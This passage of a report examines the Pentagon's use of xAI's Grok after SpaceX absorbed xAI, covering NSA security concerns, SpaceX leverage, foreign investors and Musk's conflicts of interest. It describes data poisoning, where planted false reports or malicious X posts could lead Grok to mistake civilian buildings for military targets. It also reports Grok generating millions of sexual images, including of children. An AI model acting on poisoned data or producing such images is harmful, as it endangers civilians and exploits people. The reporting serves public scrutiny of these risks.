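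Grok reached the military's targeting software before it reached the general office portal. The term "all lawful use" matters far more for targeting than for office work. A source told Axios that people on unclassified systems would mostly be making slides a little faster, not developing autonomous weapons.

### Safety objections and the Pentagon's answers

The most serious objection came from inside the government. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. Warren (2026) quoted this report in a letter to Hegseth on March 15 and wrote that the General Services Administration had also raised concerns. The NSA has the expertise to judge Grok's security, but the public knows its conclusion only through the newspaper's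 sources, and does not know what tests it ran or whether xAI has since fixed the problems.

People who had reviewed Grok for government use told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. An enemy might, for example, plant false reports that lead the model to mistake a civilian building for a military one. Grok's access to posts on X, which SpaceX advertises as a strength, could be a weakness if the government version uses them, because anyone can post there.

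The Journal also reported that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety. The official resigned partly because safety had become "an afterthought" in the push to adopt AI.

Other objections concern the public chatbot. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation the day of Hegseth's January speech, according to Michigan Public. Warren also cited hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that had appeared in Google search results.

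These failures show that xAI released features to millions of people without adequate safeguards, which matters more if the Pentagon relies on xAI's own testing. They provide little direct evidence about Maven, because Google cannot index a classified network and an analyst has no obvious use for a tool that undresses people in photographs.

Warren asked whether it does in her March letter. She also requested the February agreement, an explanation of how the Pentagon would prevent leaks and wrong targeting decisions, and details of any formal testing. In a July letter, she extended her questions to all eight companies and asked how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information. She also wrote that the department had still not given Congress meaningful details of the contracts.

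The Pentagon's public answers have mostly not addressed the risk of a poisoned model. Michael stresses that several suppliers are safer than one. Having several helps if a company withdraws or falls behind, but it helps much less with a poisoned model unless people check its answers against another model or the original intelligence. Stanley's sworn view that Grok is suitable for Secret and Top Secret work is closer to a reply because he gave it three months after Warren's first letter, but the quoted passages contain no test results and do not mention the NSA's review.

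No newer test of Grok's government version has surfaced either. The IL5 clearance is progress because it means officials have examined how the service protects data, but it does not cover whether Grok gives correct answers or resists manipulation. The xAI papers released to The Intercept also do not show this. They have no oversight section, but they leave out the agreement for classified networks, where such a section would matter most.

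## Security questions raised by putting xAI inside SpaceX

The merger appeals to the military because a company that builds the satellites, the network and the model could design all three to work together. SpaceX's satellites can track moving objects and carry data, and a model such as Grok can help sort through what they collect. *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Space Force gave SpaceX an agreement in 2026 worth up to $4.16 billion to help develop satellites that track aircraft from orbit.

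No public evidence shows Grok working with SpaceX's satellites in this way. Its known military uses, in Maven and on GenAI.mil, do not depend on rockets, and OpenAI, which owns no rockets, supplies models to both. The benefits xAI gets from SpaceX today are money and perhaps a shorter route through the security clearance system.

### What Starshield AI is

The US Department of War used the name "Starshield AI" in August 2026 without explaining it. Eight months earlier, the department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* had called the same product line "xAI for Government". The glossary in SpaceX's June 2026 filing lists Starshield and xAI Gov separately and has no entry for Starshield AI.

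The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* says that the Pentagon signed its contract with Starshield AI more than a year before the August launch, but that contract went to xAI, which SpaceX did not yet own. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX renamed xAI's government business in the summer of 2026. Starshield AI could be a registered company, a division of SpaceX or just a brand.

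Starshield AI's legal structure affects whether it needs its own facility clearance, which a company must have before it can do classified work. The government reviews a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so Starshield AI needs its own clearance if it is a separate company. If it is a division of SpaceX, it could work under SpaceX's clearance.

Grok may well benefit from SpaceX's cleared staff and facilities, but nobody has documented it. SpaceX told investors that getting clearances for buildings and staff is slow and uncertain, so xAI would save time if it could use SpaceX's. Staff do move between the units. In June 2026, a Starlink engineer took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). But that job concerns Grok in general, and xAI was already advertising jobs for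 engineers with clearances seven months before the merger.

### Drones and computing capacity

Two weeks after the merger, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI had together entered a secretive Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that act on spoken orders. For example, an officer might tell a swarm to search a valley, and software would work out where each drone should fly. Musk had earlier joined others in arguing against making "new tools for killing people". Bloomberg's sources did not establish that the companies had won anything or built a working swarm.

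The other project is a possible deal to run AI models for the Pentagon in SpaceX's data centers. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was discussing the deal, which could be worth billions of dollars. Edwards recounts that the computing capacity would serve users including the NSA and ordinary service members. The Pentagon was also asking Congress for $30 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" of high-end chips. No deal had been signed, and the Journal's sources said the talks could still fail.

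A computing deal could make the Pentagon more dependent on SpaceX than Grok does. Staff who dislike Grok can use ChatGPT instead, but if both models ran in SpaceX's data centers, switching between them would not reduce the Pentagon's reliance on the company.

### Could SpaceX use its rockets as leverage?

Critics worry that a government that cannot do without SpaceX's launches will find it hard to refuse the company's terms on AI, or to drop Grok if it performs badly. Dependence on the launches would have this effect only if Musk were willing to use one business as leverage for another, or if officials feared that he might.

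The merger could worsen the existing shortage. SpaceX told investors that it may put its own launches ahead of "additional U.S. government contracts" to get its AI computing satellites into orbit. This gives SpaceX a new reason to turn down government work, though the warning does not cover launches the government has already ordered.

Musk threatened to use such leverage during his June 2025 quarrel with President Trump. After Trump threatened the contracts of Musk's companies, Musk said SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, which Trevithick and Rogoway describe as the only reliable American vehicle for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He dropped the threat after another X user advised him to cool off.

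Musk had threatened an essential public service over an unrelated dispute, which is what the critics fear. But he backed down quickly, and SpaceX also has a lot to lose. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) noted that the company has warned investors that a falling-out with the administration could hurt its government business. The Pentagon awarded xAI its contract less than six weeks after the quarrel. That could mean officials felt unable to say no, or that both sides had calmed down.

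A more serious case came between October 13 and 24, 2026, when restrictions on Starlink and Starshield disrupted Ukrainian military communications, including links to the drones that intercept Russian drones and missiles. Ukraine reported new disruptions on November 12. The next day, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) told Musk in a letter to preserve his records and said the restrictions had also endangered American personnel.

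Nobody has established who ordered the restrictions. According to the senators, Musk said decisions about Starshield belonged to the US military and ultimately the president. Hegseth suggested SpaceX could impose limits on its own under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said decisions about Starlink access were up to the company.

If Hegseth is right, the Pentagon has let SpaceX have a say over military operations, which it refused to let Anthropic have. A satellite company that can slow a network during an air raid has more power than an AI company that forbids certain uses of its model. If Musk is right, SpaceX was carrying out government policy, and the episode gives little evidence of how dangerous it is to rely on the company.

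*SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reported that lawmakers may examine how the military came to rely so heavily on SpaceX. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, has warned that Congress could restrict money for SpaceX systems unless it gets answers. Two House Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick and Mike Turner, raised similar concerns on television on December 6, according to *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). One of them suggested that the Pentagon might build its own satellite communications system.

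Grok is much easier to replace than a rocket, which is the best reply to the worry about AI. Jamison's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has the same clearance as Grok on GenAI.mil. Gemini is there too, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells staff they can now get "a first, second and third opinion". The Pentagon has also shown that it can remove a model it depends on, since it moved its Maven work off Claude within months.

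Having alternatives does not help if officials are afraid to use them. If the Pentagon overlooked a fault in Grok that it would have punished in a rival's model, that would be evidence of such fear. The closest example is its decision to go ahead with Grok despite the security concerns the NSA reportedly had. But xAI had accepted "all lawful use" when Anthropic would not, which explains the decision without any pressure from SpaceX's launch business.

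### Foreign shareholders

US law allows foreigners, including Chinese investors, to own shares in a military contractor, but the government is concerned about "foreign ownership, control or influence" (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to affect its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This is true even if the foreign interest has not used that power.

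A company seeking a facility clearance must declare its foreign ties on a standard form, including any foreign holder of 5% or more of a class of its shares, foreign citizens on its board, and significant foreign debts or income. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees cleared contractors, then decides what protections are needed. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution denying the investor access to classified information may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government can require the owner to transfer its voting rights to approved US citizens. A company that refuses suitable protections can lose its clearance.

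Much of the evidence about Chinese money in SpaceX comes from a corporate lawsuit in Delaware. Iqbaljit Kahlon runs Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm that bought SpaceX shares and sold investors stakes in the funds that held them. In testimony that ProPublica obtained, he said SpaceX "obviously" had Chinese investors and that some were "directly on the cap table", meaning the company's list of shareholders. Other testimony indicated that SpaceX accepted Chinese money if it came through the Cayman Islands or similar places. Foreigners often buy US shares this way to save tax, but experts told ProPublica it was strange for the American company to prefer it. The records contain no allegation that the investments broke the law or that the Chinese government directed them.

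*Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) reported that a list of Kahlon's investors became public in June 2026. At least a dozen had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, and each invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. Even $40 million would have bought only about 0.12% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. Musk holds more than 80% of the votes, so none of these investors could control the company.

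Access to information is harder to rule out. One investor on the list, David Su, co-founded a Beijing venture capital firm that has backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX. The US government sanctioned two satellite companies the firm had invested in, alleging that they helped Russia's Wagner mercenary group. Su's firm told ProPublica that he had received no private information about SpaceX. A lawyer for Tomales Bay said its investors saw only the funds' financial figures, and that some people with addresses in China or Russia were citizens of other countries who lived elsewhere.

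However, minutes of a 2021 meeting show Kahlon promising a potential Chinese investor quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with its chief financial officer. He was making a sales pitch and may not have kept these promises. Such access is still more worrying than the size of the stakes, because a small investor with a good contact can learn more than a large shareholder who only receives annual reports.

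Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Hegseth about the investors on February 5, 2026, three days after the merger took effect. They asked how much of SpaceX belonged to Chinese investors, whether those investors could see private information, and whether the Pentagon had ever reviewed the company for FOCI (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They argued that a 2021 defense law requires the Pentagon to examine contractors such as SpaceX, and said that SpaceX's purchase of xAI made their questions "even more salient". They acknowledged that no public information showed how large the Chinese holdings were or whether they had brought any influence.

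The senators wanted answers by February 20, but no Pentagon reply is publicly known. SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions either. It barred mainland Chinese and Hong Kong investors from its public share sale in June, citing "regulatory and compliance risks", according to a Bloomberg report that ProPublica quoted. The ban suggests SpaceX takes the issue seriously, but it does not address people who had already invested.

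The merger also brought in shareholders backed by foreign governments. Fortune (2026) lists the state funds of Qatar and Oman among xAI's investors, along with MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. The best documented case is HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger. HUMAIN called itself a "significant minority shareholder". After its shares converted, it owned about 0.24% of the combined company, according to The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*.

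HUMAIN's 0.24% stake is far below the 5% at which a cleared company must declare a foreign shareholder, but its business with xAI may give it more influence than its shares do. The two companies plan a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, and the country has agreed to roll out Grok. The government's form covers foreign income as well as shares because a large business partner can make demands that a small shareholder cannot.

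China may have a similar hold on Musk himself, since his car company, Tesla, builds many of its cars there. In 2025 Trump said he had stopped Musk from receiving a secret Pentagon briefing on China because "Elon has a lot of business in China". Counting foreign shareholders would not reveal this problem, because Musk is an American citizen.

### Musk as adviser and supplier

Musk worked for the government from January to May 2025 as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who serve no more than 130 days a year. He led the administration's cost-cutting effort while running companies that sold to the agencies under review.

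A criminal law forbids federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver. The term covers choosing the winner of a contract but generally not broad policy, such as whether the military needs more satellites. The White House said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to identify his own conflicts.

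*Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a partisan report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists as questionable dozens of actions by Musk and people working for him. It says that some of them may have broken the conflict-of-interest law, but that not all did. If the Pentagon added xAI to its program late, as a former official's account suggests, the company could have come under consideration in the spring of 2025, while Musk, its owner, was a federal employee. There is no public evidence that he had anything to do with it.

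Musk returned to an official role on September 30, 2026, when Hegseth named him to lead a 120-day study called Project Meridian with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. The study covers AI, robotics, autonomous weapons and operations in space, according to *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The recommendations are due on January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex.

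SpaceX sells or hopes to sell products in several of these fields, and it had entered the Pentagon's drone contest seven months earlier. McQue and Bowman (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that both SpaceX and Anduril could profit from the study's advice on autonomous weapons. The New York Times wrote that Musk had brought "a raft of potential new conflicts of interest" (quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk and His Conflicts of Interest Are Back*, 2026).

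The Pentagon has reason to consult people who build rockets and drones, because they know things about the technology that officials do not. The study also cannot set policy, and the department's chief technology officer manages it. But nonbinding advice can still influence spending, and an adviser may learn what the military wants before competitors do. Luckey's presence is not much of a check on Musk, because both men's companies would gain if the Pentagon bought more autonomous weapons.

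The conflict-of-interest law may not apply to Musk's work on the study. The law covers him only if the government has made him an employee, and a study of future warfare could be too broad to count as a "particular matter" under it. The Pentagon has not disclosed the terms of pay for the project, and there is no public sign that Musk has stepped aside from the parts of the study that concern SpaceX's business.

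### Separating the public Grok from classified work

Other companies sell to both consumers and the military. Google, for example, runs YouTube and a public chatbot while supplying Gemini to the Pentagon. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so someone chatting with Grok on X cannot reach the version in Maven.

The government and public versions of Grok are harder to separate during training. They come from the same model family, and SpaceX says it develops its AI partly with posts from X. Malicious posts could therefore poison the training data before the model reached a classified network. In its filing, SpaceX acknowledges past allegations that Grok is vulnerable to data poisoning. xAI could reduce the risk by filtering the posts or leaving them out of the government version's training data, but it has not said publicly whether it does either.

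Information could also leak in the other direction. SpaceX warns investors that the use of AI could lead to the disclosure of classified information. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in investor filings, so this warning is not evidence of a leak. A leak would most likely come through someone with access to both sides, such as an engineer who copied a classified conversation to help fix the public chatbot. Staff with security clearances know that this would be a crime.

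Legal trouble at one of the group's businesses can also affect another. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's money in the country because of alleged offenses by X, though the two companies were then connected only through Musk. Now that they are part of the same group, a foreign court that objects to Grok's sexual images has an even more obvious reason to target SpaceX's satellite business.

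A few safeguards are on record. The version of Grok on GenAI.mil has passed the Pentagon's IL5 review, some of SpaceX's contracts require cleared buildings and staff, and the rules on foreign ownership apply to any cleared company. These safeguards don't show whether posts from X help train the model the Pentagon uses for targeting, which the department could disclose without revealing secrets.
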